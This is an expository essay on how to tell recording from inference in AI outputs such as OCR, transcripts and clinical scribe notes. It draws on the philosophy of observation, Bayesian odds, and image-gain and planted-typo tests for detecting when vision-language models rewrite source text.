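# Recording and inference in the outputs of AI systems

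## What is meant by a record and by an inference

AI systems now write many of the documents that people treat as records. They turn speech into transcripts and scanned pages into text, condense meetings into minutes, file messages under labels and log their own activity. Readers mostly take these outputs as plain reports of something that exists apart from the system. But the trained model that produced them may have filled a gap, chosen what to keep or made a judgement. Whether a principled line separates recording from inferring is partly a philosophical question, but it also matters in practice because several laws already treat the two differently.

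Take a scanned page with the word "prbolem" on it. The software that reads the page returns "problem". Has it recorded the page?

The example comes from *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to illustrate the tendency of vision-language models to replace what is written with something more probable. These are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) that also take images as input and write text about them. The letters on the page are fully legible, so the image contains all the evidence needed to copy the word correctly. But training has made "problem" far more probable than "prbolem", so the model writes "problem". Older optical character recognition (OCR) software, which works character by character, would normally return the typo.

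An office worker who wants to search a thousand invoices would probably accept "problem" as a record of a page that reads "prbolem", and would welcome the correction. A historian editing a manuscript would not, nor would a lawyer whose case depends on the misspelling. The office worker's view is defensible, because the instruction "Copy the text and correct obvious misspellings" leaves only one candidate for "prbolem". In "a letter fro my sister", however, "for" and "from" both fit, so the choice depends on something other than the instruction and the page.

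### Three senses of "inference"

Some of the confusion arises because engineers use "inference" to mean running a trained model. The OECD's *What is AI?* applies the word to the stage when a finished system, usually one already in use, turns an input into an output. In this sense "problem" was an inference, but "prbolem" would also have been one if the model had copied the page correctly, so the engineering sense doesn't distinguish a copy from a guess.

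In ordinary speech, to infer is to draw a conclusion from evidence. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) quotes an international standard that defines inference similarly, as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". This definition is slightly too wide for the scanned page, because it would include adding up the prices on a receipt, even though the prices already determine the total. In the narrower, evidential sense, an inference is a conclusion that goes beyond what the source determines.

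The EU's AI Act uses "infer" in yet another sense. It defines an AI system partly by its capacity to infer how to generate outputs, and the European Commission reads that phrase as also covering the building phase, when training derives a model from data. A transcription program can therefore meet the Act's test before anyone uses it, even if it then copies text exactly.

The dispute about "prbolem" is a dispute about the evidential sense, and "inference" with no qualifier has that meaning from here on.

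### The basic terms

The source is whatever an output purports to report. For somebody filling in an expenses claim, the source is the receipt.

An output is a record if its source determines its content under a convention that can be stated without mentioning the model. Copying "£14.20" from a receipt into an expense claim makes a record, because the convention (the same digits in the same order) settles the right answer and anyone who can read could apply it. Requiring that the convention not mention the model excludes outputs that can be checked only against the system that made them. If a company's software rates a voice 63 out of 100 for warmth, and nobody can explain what 63 means except by running the software again, the rating is not a record.

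A learned prior is what a model has learned in training to expect before it looks at the source. A phone keyboard relies almost entirely on a prior when it offers "you" after "thank". Priors are useful where the source has gaps, and people rely on their own when they read bad handwriting. Rewriting is the narrower case in which a model replaces something legible in the source with something more probable. Lee and colleagues contrast it with an earlier experiment by He and colleagues, who hid characters with blur and obstruction and tested whether models would guess at them. Guessing at a hidden letter fills a gap, whereas a model that returns "problem" is overriding evidence it had.

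A model judgement is a choice that the source leaves open, that the model makes, and that can affect what a reader decides. For example, an email program that condenses a long message to two lines has to choose which points to keep. If it leaves out a deadline, the reader may miss it. Such a summary can mislead even when it is faithful, in the technical sense that the source supports everything it states.

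### Four candidate criteria

The simplest proposal is to call any output that a learned model helped produce an inference, and everything else a record. Anyone who knows how a system works can apply this criterion. It also reflects a real warning sign, since general-purpose vision-language models mostly handled altered text worse than older OCR did. But it covers a great deal, including OCR itself, which uses textbook AI methods, as the OECD points out, although the general public no longer thinks of it as AI. Learned models also differ greatly. When Lee and colleagues scrambled the letters inside words, the share of a model's errors on those words that restored the original spelling ranged from zero to 59%. The criterion puts models at both ends of that range in the same class, so it seems to miss what people were worried about.

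Source dependence instead concerns behaviour, specifically how far an output would change if the source were different. By this criterion, a record follows its source even when the source is improbable. Philosophers have developed a version of this idea for photographs. Cohen and Meskin describe Kendall Walton's view in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*. If your ancestor had been smiling rather than frowning, the photograph would have looked different, and the difference would not have had to depend on anyone's beliefs. A painted portrait might also have changed, but only through what the painter noticed and thought. For Walton, this explains why people accept photographs as evidence but hesitate over paintings.

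Cohen and Meskin reject Walton's further claim that one literally sees the ancestor in the photograph. They work with a related notion of information, taken from Fred Dretske, which they explain with a thermometer. The thermometer carries information about its room because

P(room is at 72°F | thermometer reads 72°F) is much higher than P(room is at 72°F | thermometer does not read 72°F).

A thermometer reading of 72°F in one room carries no information about a second room that happens to be at 72°F too, because the reading would not change if the second room cooled down.

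The second room illustrates what can go wrong in transcription. If the page contains the correctly spelled word "problem" and the model returns "problem", the output matches, but it might have been the same whatever the page had in that spot. Only an improbable source, such as a typo, can show whether the model copied the word or inferred it, so tests on clean text do not detect rewriting. The photograph example does not settle whether a learned prior is more like a lens or a painter's opinion.

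A claim is checkable if somebody could verify it with the source alone. Roth and Ayers (2026), in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice*, argue for something close to this criterion. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, and Roth and Ayers sort the parts of the note by how each part's assertions relate to the data the tool had. They leave the tool's internal computation out of the definition because the clinician who signs the note cannot inspect it and different internal designs can produce identical notes. Checkability covers only what an output asserts, so a checker can confirm every sentence of a summary without noticing that something was left out.

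The last candidate criterion is an output's role. By this criterion, an output stops being a mere record once it shapes a decision. This comes closest to what regulators care about, but it classifies an output's uses more than its contents, and the same sentence can have several uses.

### One consultation, five outputs

Suppose a patient tells a doctor that they have been sleeping badly since spring and can't be bothered with anything. A phone on the desk records the conversation. The system behind it keeps the audio file and produces a transcript, a half-page summary, the label "low mood" and a recommendation to start treatment for depression. The four criteria sort these outputs as follows.

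| Output | Mechanism | Dependence | Checkability | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio file | record | record | record | record |
| Transcript | inference | record, except for words that do not follow the audio | record | record |
| Summary | inference | varies from line to line | mostly record | record, if a clinician reviews it |
| Label "low mood" | inference | record, if it tracks the patient | record only if the patient said it | record only if the patient said it |
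| Recommendation | inference | record, if it tracks the patient | inference | inference |

In the mechanism column, only the audio file counts as a record. Some phones clean up speech with a trained model before saving it, and in that case the column contains no records.

Dependence can hold for one part of a step's output and fail for another, so it doesn't separate whole steps from each other. *AI Voice Transcription (II)*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of a system that writes "Hitler" where the surname was "Schindler", perhaps because of an accent or the speed of speech. That word no longer follows the recording, though the words around it may. Testing for dependence gives odd results for later steps. If the label would have been different for a patient who spoke differently, it depends on the patient as the thermometer's reading depends on the room,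 and it passes the test. The recommendation can pass for the same reason. Few people would call either one a record, so dependence seems to be necessary for a record but not sufficient.

It also matters which source one means. Roth and Ayers describe a patient with worsening depression whose physical signs a psychiatrist would have seen. The scribe writes "normal psychomotor activity" based on the patient's coherent answers. That phrase depends on the transcript but not on how the patient moved, because the recording didn't contain the patient's movements.

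By the test of checkability, the transcript and most of the summary are records. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* describes a borderline case, in which a scribe turned the question "could you hear any voices?" into the phrase "denied auditory hallucinations". The study counts this as an accurate translation. Someone with the recording and a little medical vocabulary can confirm it, since "denied" makes it a claim about what the patient answered. The same study mentions a scribe that described a patient's affect, the outward show of emotion, as "euphoric" when it was not. A recording is much less help in checking that description. "Low mood" is a record if the patient used those words, because a listener can find them, and an inference if the system concluded it from a flat voice, because a listener can then only form a second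 opinion. As for the recommendation, Roth and Ayers accept that one can evaluate a diagnostic formulation against the recording, but the recording does not contain the patient's longer history, which might support or undermine the formulation.

The clearest worked example of role comes from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK. Its guidance *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) does not class a scribe as a device if it only transcribes or summarises for a clinician to review. A scribe that offers "generated insights" with suggested diagnoses is a device. Clinical codes stay exempt when the software matches them to terms somebody spoke aloud and deduces nothing from what was implicit, so the treatment of "low mood" again depends on the patient's words. The MHRA also describes two scribes with identical functions,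 only one of which is a device, because its manufacturer advertises it as guiding diagnosis and treatment. The MHRA would classify the two differently even if they produced identical summaries. A doctor who later meets the patient for the first time, and reads only the summary, will act on it regardless of how the scribe was advertised.

### Why the line matters

Roth and Ayers worry that people check a document according to what they take it to be. A pop-up alert is visibly a suggestion, whereas a scribe's guess about a patient's mental state appears in the same format and place as a clinician's findings, with "the documentary authority of examined fact". They propose a provenance label that shows which parts of an output the system copied, which it inferred, and from what.

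Users check AI output unevenly. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom regularly used generative AI for clinical documents. These users reported verifying an average of 70% of outputs line by line, and 64% of them had encountered an error that could have affected a patient. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, though the correlation was modest (−0.31). *Ambient AI in primary care* reports that among British GPs who use AI scribes, 41% correct nearly all the generated documentation and 16% correct a tenth of it or less. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and neither compared the checking of transcripts with the checking of suggested diagnoses, so they don't directly show that people check records less than opinions. That claim is a reasonable extension of research on automation bias, the tendency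 to accept automated output. The risk of not checking is better documented. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

Rules also depend on the distinction between recording and inference. The MHRA's exemption assumes that a clinician will catch the mistakes, but critics cited by the BMJ Group's *AI scribes* object that doctors have no training in judging the accuracy of these products. In Spain, the AEPD treats transcription as ordinary processing of personal data but warns in *AI voice transcription* that a service faces much stricter rules if it also infers emotions or other sensitive information from the voice. The AEPD also holds that "a transcription is not a neutral text" and that the legal duty of accuracy applies to it.

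Rules are sometimes stricter for records than for inferences. The EU's Data Act obliges companies to share the data that connected products generate, but a recital reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, sets apart "information inferred or derived from such data", which companies need not share. A manufacturer of connected cars therefore has reason to call its output an inference, unlike a manufacturer of medical scribes, which has reason to call its output a record.

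## The argument that every output is an inference

If every output were an inference, the car manufacturer would be right about its data and the scribe manufacturer wrong about its notes, whatever either product did. Some well-known philosophy of science seems to lead to that conclusion. The argument has two premises:

1. Every observation or measurement relies on assumptions.
2. Whatever relies on assumptions is an inference.

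If this argument is right, there are no records. A thermometer reading, a transcript and a diagnosis would all be inferences that differ only in how much confidence they deserve, and a law that treated them as different in kind would rest on a mistake.

### Assumptions in seeing

Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century physicist and physiologist, held that perception consists of unconscious inferences. Many arrangements of objects could produce the pattern of light that reaches the eye. Helmholtz thought that the mind settles on the arrangement that would normally cause such a pattern, and that the viewer notices only the result.

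*The Terminal Obsession* (Norton, 2025) traces the modern term "theory-laden" to the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, who wrote in 1958 that "seeing is a 'theory-laden' undertaking". Tycho Brahe thought the sun circled the earth, and Johannes Kepler thought the earth circled the sun. Hanson argued that in one sense they did not see the same thing in the east at dawn. Norton objects that Hanson conflates two meanings of "see". Two people can get the same visual stimulation from a house although only one of them recognises it as a childhood home.

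Thomas Kuhn relied on an experiment that is close to a human version of the "prbolem" example. The psychologists Bruner and Postman briefly showed people playing cards, some of them impossible, such as a black four of hearts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), the subjects reported seeing a normal red four of hearts. They said that something looked wrong only after repeated exposures, and described the cards correctly later still. Kuhn concluded that things look different to people with different concepts.

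The encyclopedia also describes the work of Arthur Worthington, who began studying the splashes of falling drops in 1875. He lit each drop with a flash and then drew the splash from memory, and the splashes he drew were symmetrical. When he switched to photography in 1894, the splashes turned out to be irregular. Worthington went back to his old drawings and found that he had in fact drawn some lopsided splashes, which he had dismissed as accidents.

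The philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that we can avoid this problem by relying on what experience gives us before we apply any concept to it. As Norton summarises the objection, the "given" has to be independent of everything else a person knows in order to serve as the foundation, but that independence prevents it from supporting any further claim. The audio file in the doctor's office has a similar limitation. Its long list of sound-pressure values involves little interpretation, but the values aren't a statement that the patient sleeps badly. Somebody or something that knows English has to interpret them to get that statement.

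### Assumptions in instruments

Instruments also depend on assumptions. A nurse who takes a thermometer reading as the patient's temperature relies on several claims about how thermometers respond to heat. If those claims were false, the reading would be worthless, even if the nurse had never heard of them. Helmholtz timed an electric current too brief to perceive by letting it deflect a needle and calculating the duration from the size of the deflection, assuming the two were proportional.

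Parker (2016), in *Reanalyses and Observations*, reports that some philosophers and measurement specialists, including Eran Tal, think virtually all scientific measurement involves inference. They distinguish an instrument's indication, such as the water level in a rain gauge, from the outcome, which is how much rain fell. A measurement model connects the two by describing how the instrument interacts with what it measures and with anything that interferes. For example, wind carries some rain past the gauge, so meteorologists may correct the level using an equation that includes wind speed and precipitation type. Tal (2017), in *Calibration*, describes calibration as establishing a reliable relation between indications and features of the measured object.

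Parker applies this view to the hard case of reanalyses, datasets that reconstruct past weather at regular intervals. Because the surviving observations have gaps, a weather model supplies a forecast as a first guess, and software adjusts the guess to fit the observations. This procedure is called data assimilation. Researchers often call the results "observations" and treat them that way, though some climate scientists warn against doing so.

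Parker finds most of the supposed differences smaller than they seem. Rain gauges involve inference too. Equations that link one time to another, as forecasts do, can be as accurate as equations about a single moment. Some well-known surface temperature records also fill gaps by interpolating from stations that are sometimes far away, and scientists call those records observational without controversy. For Parker, the main difference is that people understand the errors in reanalyses less well. A thermometer's manufacturer can calibrate it and tell customers how far off it may be, but nobody has an accurate picture of the whole atmosphere to compare a reanalysis with. Many reanalyses come with no estimate of error, so if their results are measurements, they are incomplete.

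This seems to support the sceptic, but Parker also identifies a difference that matters more for recording than for meteorology. With most familiar instruments, the readings and some background theory are enough to determine a best estimate, but a reanalysis also needs a prior. Parker doesn't think this difference is necessarily important, since an accurate prior can lead to an accurate result. That is reasonable if the aim is to know what the weather was, but a value that came largely from the forecast is poor evidence of whether the forecasting model was right.

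### Relying on an assumption without inferring from it

The first premise withstands these objections, and hardly anyone now denies it. The second is much weaker. A mercury thermometer relies on mercury expanding with heat, in the sense that it would not work otherwise. But a child who reads the number off the scale doesn't use that expansion as a premise. The sceptic can reply, as Helmholtz argued, that inferences need not be conscious. But "inference" then covers both reading a thermometer and diagnosing depression, and people who want to distinguish the two will need another term.

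In the evidential sense, a conclusion is an inference if it goes beyond what the source establishes. For example, the eighteenth-century chemist Joseph Priestley examined an unknown gas by running it into a tube of water, adding nitric oxide and checking how far the water level moved. He thought the movement measured phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release. Antoine Lavoisier learned the method from him, gave up phlogiston and took the movement to show how much oxygen the gas contained. The two still reported the same water levels. Reading a level involves assumptions, such as that the marks on the glass are in the right places, but the chemists shared those. They disagreed about what the level meant, and they could not resolve that by reading the tube.

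Norton calls the general procedure "winding back". A chain of stages connects an event to the report of it, and when two theories are in dispute, one can usually go back along the chain to a stage that can be described without either of them. In 1851 Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in moving water and interpreted the result through the theory of the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. Einstein rejected the ether but could still use the result, because it could be described in terms of a refractive index, the speed of the water and a shift in interference fringes. Norton holds that no stage in the chain is free of all theory, and that a stage only needs to be free of the theories in dispute.

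The drawback is that nothing is permanently a record. People can rely on a transcript when they disagree about what a witness meant, but if they disagree about whether the witness said "can" or "can't", they have to go back to the audio. Norton concedes that going back is impossible when nobody kept the earlier stages, as happens if an AI scribe deletes the recording after writing the note.

### Photographs, gauges and neutrinos

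*Transparent Pictures* (Walton, 1984) offers the photograph as the best-known case of a depiction that nobody had to infer. Walton's thesis is that photographs are transparent, so that people literally see through them. A common objection is that you can tell where a dog is in relation to you by seeing it, but not by seeing its photograph. The thesis still has defenders, including *Seeing Through Photographs* (2021), which argues that the transparency isn't metaphorical. Only the part of Walton's view that concerns causes matters for the question about recording. Edwin Martin, a critic, quotes Walton as requiring that things cause visual experiences "in a purely mechanical manner". Drawings and painted portraits don't meet that requirement.

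Walton remarks that photographs routinely include "stray chickens, facial warts, clutters of dirty dishes". A chicken appears in the picture whether or not anyone noticed it. Worthington's camera likewise recorded the lopsided splashes without anyone having to notice them. Photography relies on many assumptions about lenses and film, so the second premise would make every photograph an inference, even though no step in the process involves a conclusion about the chicken.

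Fred Dretske's account of information makes a similar point without mentioning minds. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines what a signal r tells a receiver who already knows k. The signal carries the information that s is F if and only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

On Dretske's account, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, the probability of petrol is 1. Cohen and Meskin's version, which they apply to a thermometer, requires only that the reading make the temperature much more probable. One of Dretske's reasons for requiring certainty is that errors can accumulate when copies are made from copies. If a transcript is right about the audio with probability 0.91, and a summary is right about the transcript with the same probability, the summary may be right about the audio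 with a probability of only about 0.83, assuming independent errors that don't cancel out. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, each step would pass the information on, but the summary might still fail to carry the information in the audio.

Another reason can be illustrated with a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Someone who draws a ball without looking has a 94% chance of holding a red one, but doesn't know that it is red. Software that always answered "red" would be right 94% of the time, but its answers would carry no information about any particular ball. A dirty colour sensor that was right 90% of the time would be less accurate, but its answers would depend at least partly on the ball. A learned prior on its own works like the software that always answers "red". So the sceptic's scale of confidence seems to measure the wrong thing, since one can be very confident in an output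 that doesn't depend on the source at all.

What a person learns from a message can depend on what they already know, but that doesn't make it a matter of opinion. In Dretske's chess example, a player learns from a message that an opponent's knight is not on a particular square. If the player already knows that the opponent's own pieces occupy all but one of the other squares the knight could have moved to, the player also learns where the knight is.

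*The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (Shapere, 1982) extends observation far beyond ordinary seeing. Physicists speak of observing the centre of the sun by detecting neutrinos, which almost never interact with anything on their way out, whereas light from the centre interacts many times before it escapes. *The epistemological status of the direct and indirect observation distinction* (Ahmed, 2025) quotes Shapere's definition, under which a thing is directly observable if information can travel "without interference" from it to a suitable receptor, which need not be a person.

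Shapere denies the second premise. An objector could say that detecting neutrinos takes so much physics that the result must be an inference. Shapere answers that this uses "inference" in a logical sense, in which any calculation counts. He holds that, for the purposes of knowledge, a result is inferential only if there is a specific reason to doubt it.

Ahmed thinks Shapere's answer undermines Shapere's own distinction, because confidence comes in degrees and does not reliably follow directness. People first trusted thermoscopes because the readings agreed with the human sense of warmth, and later used them to correct that sense. In football, officials can use a video replay to overrule a referee who stood next to the foul. Ahmed concludes that there is no principled line between direct and indirect observation that people can use to decide which to trust. The argument is persuasive about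 trust, but the bag of balls example shows that trustworthiness and dependence don't always go together, so applying the conclusion to recording requires further argument.

Ian Hacking, drawing on laboratory practice, argued that people see with a microscope rather than through it, so using one is more like handling a tool than looking out of a window. He also pointed out that when microscopes built on different physical principles show the same structure, it would be a strange coincidence if the structure were an artefact. Researchers can make this kind of check without first eliminating their assumptions.

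James Chadwick ran an even simpler check on a visit to the laboratory of the physicist Pettersson, where assistants watched a screen for faint flashes from charged particles and reported flashes that Ernest Rutherford's team could not find. Without telling the assistants, Chadwick switched back and forth between the normal set-up and one in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both conditions. Chadwick needed no theory of what was happening in their heads to establish that their reports didn't depend on the particles.

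### Camera or draughtsman?

A trained model can be compared to either. It is like the camera in that nobody who made it had any belief about this particular page. The engineers never saw the invoice that reads "prbolem", and no one looked at the word and decided to correct it. The software calculates its output mechanically from the image and numbers fixed in training. So the output doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs about the page, unless the model has beliefs of its own.

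The comparison with the draughtsman relies on an example by the philosopher Catharine Abell. Someone facing a mountain can try to draw it accurately, in which case the drawing will follow the mountain's shape, or can use a formula for drawing mountains, in which case the drawing's features need not depend on that mountain at all. When a model writes "problem" for "prbolem", it applies something like that formula. Film contains no information about how splashes normally look, but a model trained on millions of pages has learned patterns for almost everything a page might contain.

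Abell's example suggests that Walton's contrast combines the absence of an intervening mind with dependence on the scene. These usually occur together but don't have to, since a careful draughtsman uses his mind and still follows the mountain, and a trained model may produce a stock mountain without having any beliefs. If so, being mechanical matters only as evidence of dependence on the scene. It is good evidence for a film camera because nothing in film plays the chicken's role, but the same can't be said of a model. One transcript can resemble a photograph in one line and a formula drawing in the next, so picking one comparison for the whole model is probably a mistake.

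### Theory-ladenness in machine learning

Philosophers have recently raised Hanson's question again, this time about machine learning. Some hold that its methods need no prior understanding of the subject they are applied to. Others reply that every stage uses expert knowledge. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes Andrews's argument that machine learning can't be free of theory because the data already reflect someone's decisions about what to investigate and measure.

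Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, find both positions too simple. They compare a learned model with a standard model of epidemics, which sorts a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it and people who have had it. The standard model never moves infected people back into the first group, because its builders assume that infection brings immunity, so a theory of disease determines the form of its equations. Training a machine-learning model mostly means adjusting numbers to reduce an error score, and the same score works whether the model relates age to cancer risk or financial risk to income. Termine and colleagues call such steps "theory-indifferent", because scientists can carry them out without referring to the theory of the field. Scientists do need that theory to interpret the finished model and decide what to do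 with it.

"Theory" here means the domain knowledge of a science, such as immunology. A model trained to read pages will have a prior about spelling even if its developer never gave it a rule of English spelling. Termine and colleagues allow for something like this when they say that a model can be "infected" with theory in ways unrelated to how people built it, and that theory-indifferent construction doesn't make the result theory-free. So the fact that nobody told a model what to expect doesn't show that it merely records.

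### Two kinds of assumption

If every output depends on assumptions, the useful question is how they affect it. Astronomers once timed stars by watching them cross lines in a telescope. Nevil Maskelyne, Britain's Astronomer Royal, found that his assistant David Kinnebrook reported the crossings 0.5 to 0.8 seconds later than he did. Friedrich Bessel later showed that careful observers differ in this way quite regularly. Astronomers began to measure these differences, which they called the personal equation, and to correct for them. Eventually they could measure each observer's error using a device with artificial stars whose true crossing times were known.

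Kinnebrook's mind certainly affected the times he recorded for the stars. But a steady delay does little harm, because a later crossing still produces a later report, and anyone who knows the delay can subtract it. Rewriting cannot be corrected this way. If a model returns "problem" both for pages that read "problem" and for pages that read "prbolem", the only way to find out which page it had is to look at the page again.

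A sceptic might answer that the learned prior is part of the instrument, and that the instrument correctly reads "problem" when given "prbolem". A similar argument comes up in physics. The first evidence for gravitational waves came from radio signals, which showed that a pair of orbiting stars was losing energy. The LIGO detectors later picked up the waves themselves. One could describe the pair of stars as part of the first detector, which would make the two cases look much alike. Ahmed reports the philosopher Jamee Elder's reply that people can intervene on the detectors on earth to test and calibrate them, but can't intervene on the stars.

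That reply only partly helps with a trained model, since people can intervene on a model as much as they like. But they usually can't write down its expectations as a separate rule that somebody else could apply. The rain gauge correction is a published equation that applies to every reading, and the office worker's instruction to correct obvious misspellings is also a public rule. Without such a rule, the reader doesn't know which words the model changed, or why it changed those and not others. An assumption about the instrument can be fixed in advance and made public, but an expectation about the content pulls each result towards what such sources usually contain, which does the most damage when the source is unusual.

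When Robert Millikan measured the electron's charge, he assumed from the start that charge comes in equal units, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his experiment could have shown that it doesn't. His expectation about the answer, by contrast, decided which data he kept. On 16 April 1912, satisfied that his apparatus was working properly, he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one oil drop. Then he calculated the charge, found it out of line with his other results and wrote "Won't work". He never published the result or explained why he had left it out.

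Expectations about content do not always make an output useless as evidence. LIGO's physicists rely on models derived from general relativity to work out what produced a signal, and they also want to use the signals to test general relativity, which looks circular. To deal with this, they subtract the modelled signal from the data and check whether the remainder looks like noise. They also check whether the low-frequency and high-frequency parts of the signal agree. Either test could count against the theory. The physicists can design such tests because they know what their models predict. Nobody can set out a transcription model's expectations in the same detail, so the practical alternative is Chadwick's method of changing the source without telling the observer and seeing whether the report changes too.

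## Measuring how far an output depends on its source

Chadwick's check gave a clear answer because the assistants reported almost as many flashes when no particle could reach the screen. Most outputs of trained models are less clear-cut. A model that reads a page uses both the ink and what it learned in training about which words are likely. Probability theory offers a way to work out how much each contributed to a given word. It also explains why the same model can copy a typo from one scan and correct it on the next.

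### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of another, before anyone looks at the evidence. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence would be if the first hypothesis were true, divided by how probable it would be if the second were. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after looking at the evidence.

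Suppose a page reads "prbolem", and a model has to choose between "prbolem" and "problem". (The numbers here are invented.) From its training, the model expects "problem" 10,000 times as strongly, so the prior odds of the typo are 1 to 10,000. The scan is smudged, but the marks on it are still 200 times as likely to come from "prbolem" as from "problem". The posterior odds of the typo are

1/10,000 × 200/1 = 1/50

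and the model writes "problem". Now somebody wipes the scanner's glass and scans the page again. The letters come out sharp, and the likelihood ratio rises to 1,000,000 to 1:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000/1 = 100/1

This time the model writes "prbolem".

The model did not change between the two scans. It used the same mechanism, with the same prior and the same rule, but it guessed in one case and recorded in the other. This is a serious difficulty for the proposal to sort outputs by mechanism.

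The guess was also reasonable. If the numbers are right, 50 out of 51 smudges like this one come from pages that read "problem". A system designed to make as few mistakes as possible should write "problem" every time. The historian objects that the one mistake falls on the only page with something unusual on it, and that the output looks the same in all 51 cases.

Suppose a second model, trained mostly on children's letters, starts with prior odds of 1 to 100 for the typo. On the smudged scan its posterior odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the typo, so it writes "prbolem" and disagrees with the first model. On the clean scan its odds are 10,000 to 1, and both models write "prbolem". When the evidence is strong enough, the output hardly depends on which model reads the scan. This nearly meets the definition of a record, but a sufficiently extreme prior can override any finite amount of evidence.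 A model with prior odds of 1 to 10,000,000 would write "problem" even from the clean scan.

This calculation is an idealisation, because real models don't store these two quantities separately and multiply them. But it helps show what is puzzling about the results from Lee and colleagues, in which many models rewrote words even though every letter on the page was legible. Either those models had implausibly strong expectations, or they extracted much weaker evidence from the image than it contained, and their transcripts alone don't show which.

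### Image gain

One can estimate how much the image contributed to a word by running the model twice, once with the image and once without it. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and they give every possible next token a probability. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, a study of OCR on Ancient Greek and Arabic books, define the image gain of a token t as

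gain(t) = log p(t | image and preceding text) − log p(t | preceding text alone)

where the preceding text includes the user's instructions. A gain of zero means that the model was just as likely to write the token without the image. A positive gain means that the image made the token more likely.

The invented example shows how the measure behaves, assuming that each word is one token and that "problem" and "prbolem" are the only candidates. All logarithms are natural.

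| Word on the page | Scan | Model writes | Probability without image | Probability with image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prbolem | clean | prbolem | 0.0001 | 0.99 | +9.2 |
| prbolem | smudged | problem | 0.9999 | 0.98 | −0.02 |
| problem | clean | problem | 0.9999 | almost 1 | +0.0001 |

The copied typo has a very large gain. The other two gains are small and nearly equal, although the model got the word wrong on the smudged scan and right on the very clear page. This is because a word that is already very probable can't become much more probable. A high gain is therefore good evidence that a word came from the page, but a low gain is poor evidence that it didn't. *VIG* (2026), which uses a related measure to study how models reason about pictures, describes a token with almost no gain as "derivable from the textual context alone". That is true of "problem" on the clean page, but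 the model may still have read it from the page.

The minus sign in the middle row means that the image moved probability away from a token that still remained the most probable. Shin (2026), in *BTS*, calls the same quantity pointwise mutual information and distinguishes negative values from values near zero, which mean that the image changed little. On the smudged scan, the marks raised the probability of "prbolem" almost 200-fold, from 0.0001 to about 0.02, but this was not enough to make it the most probable.

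A test with pictures gives similar results. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) paired the same description of a cat with different pictures. A matching picture scored 0.923 on a measure of this kind, a picture of a cat that didn't fit part of the description scored 0.409, and a picture of a dog scored −0.520. Averaging such differences over everything a model might write and every image it might receive gives a quantity known in information theory as conditional mutual information. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) defines it as the uncertainty about the next token given the text, minus the uncertainty given both the text and the image.

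Shin points out that the run without an image is only a substitute for the real prior, which would be an average over all the images the model could have received. A model told to transcribe a page may behave oddly when it is given no page. The calculation also requires access to the model's probabilities, and it worked for only three of the seven systems that Karamolegkou and colleagues compared.

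Could developers use the gain to make a model stick to its source? Several teams have tried adding some multiple of the gain to each token's log probability before the model chooses. If they add it once, the effect is to count the image evidence twice. On the smudged scan that gives

1/10,000 × 200 × 200 = 4/1

and the model copies the typo. But 50 of the 51 pages that produce such a smudge read "problem", and the adjusted model would get all 50 wrong. It would depend more on its source and be much less accurate. Developers usually limit the damage by considering only tokens that are, say, at least a tenth as probable as the favourite, and that rule would exclude "prbolem" here. When Shin tried a version of the method on LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, accuracy on the hardest set of yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures rose from 83.58% to 84.50%. In longer captions the method did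 not reduce the number of invented objects, and on one measure it increased them.

### Changing the source

The perturbation test needs no access to the model's probabilities. Researchers take an ordinary text, alter it so that it becomes improbable, print the altered version clearly and ask the system to transcribe it. They compare the output with the altered text, which is now the correct answer. A system that relies on its prior tends to change the improbable text back to something more likely instead of reproducing it. Researchers also run the unaltered page so they can subtract the mistakes the system makes anyway.

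The alteration makes the prior odds very low and leaves the likelihood ratio high, whereas blurring a page lowers the likelihood ratio.

The type of alteration determines which expectations the test can detect. Karamolegkou and colleagues shuffled whole words on some pages, which tests expectations about sentences. On other pages they shuffled the letters within words, which tests expectations about spelling. Shuffling letters caused far more errors.

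Strange sequences of letters may simply be harder to read, so more errors on altered pages don't prove that a system is rewriting. Lee and colleagues therefore looked at what the systems wrote in place of the altered words. If the page has "sdanartd" and the output is "sdanarfd", the system probably misread a letter. If the output is "standard", an ordinary misreading is hard to believe, because it would have had to produce the researchers' original word by accident.

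Keeping the altered text legible can also be difficult. Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours, so shuffling them changes their shapes as well as their order. Karamolegkou and colleagues moved each letter together with its vowel marks to avoid malformed text, and measured how many shapes changed. These shape changes did not consistently explain the loss of accuracy, though the researchers could not rule out some effect.

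The result of a planted-typo test describes the system's general behaviour, not the origin of any particular word. If a system copies 99 out of 100 planted typos, there is good reason to think it also takes ordinary words from the page, which image gain can't show. But test pages are usually clean, computer-made images, while an archive's pages have stains and worn type. The likelihood ratios are therefore smaller for archive pages, and a system that passed on clean print may well start guessing.

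### The part of an image that no measurement fixes

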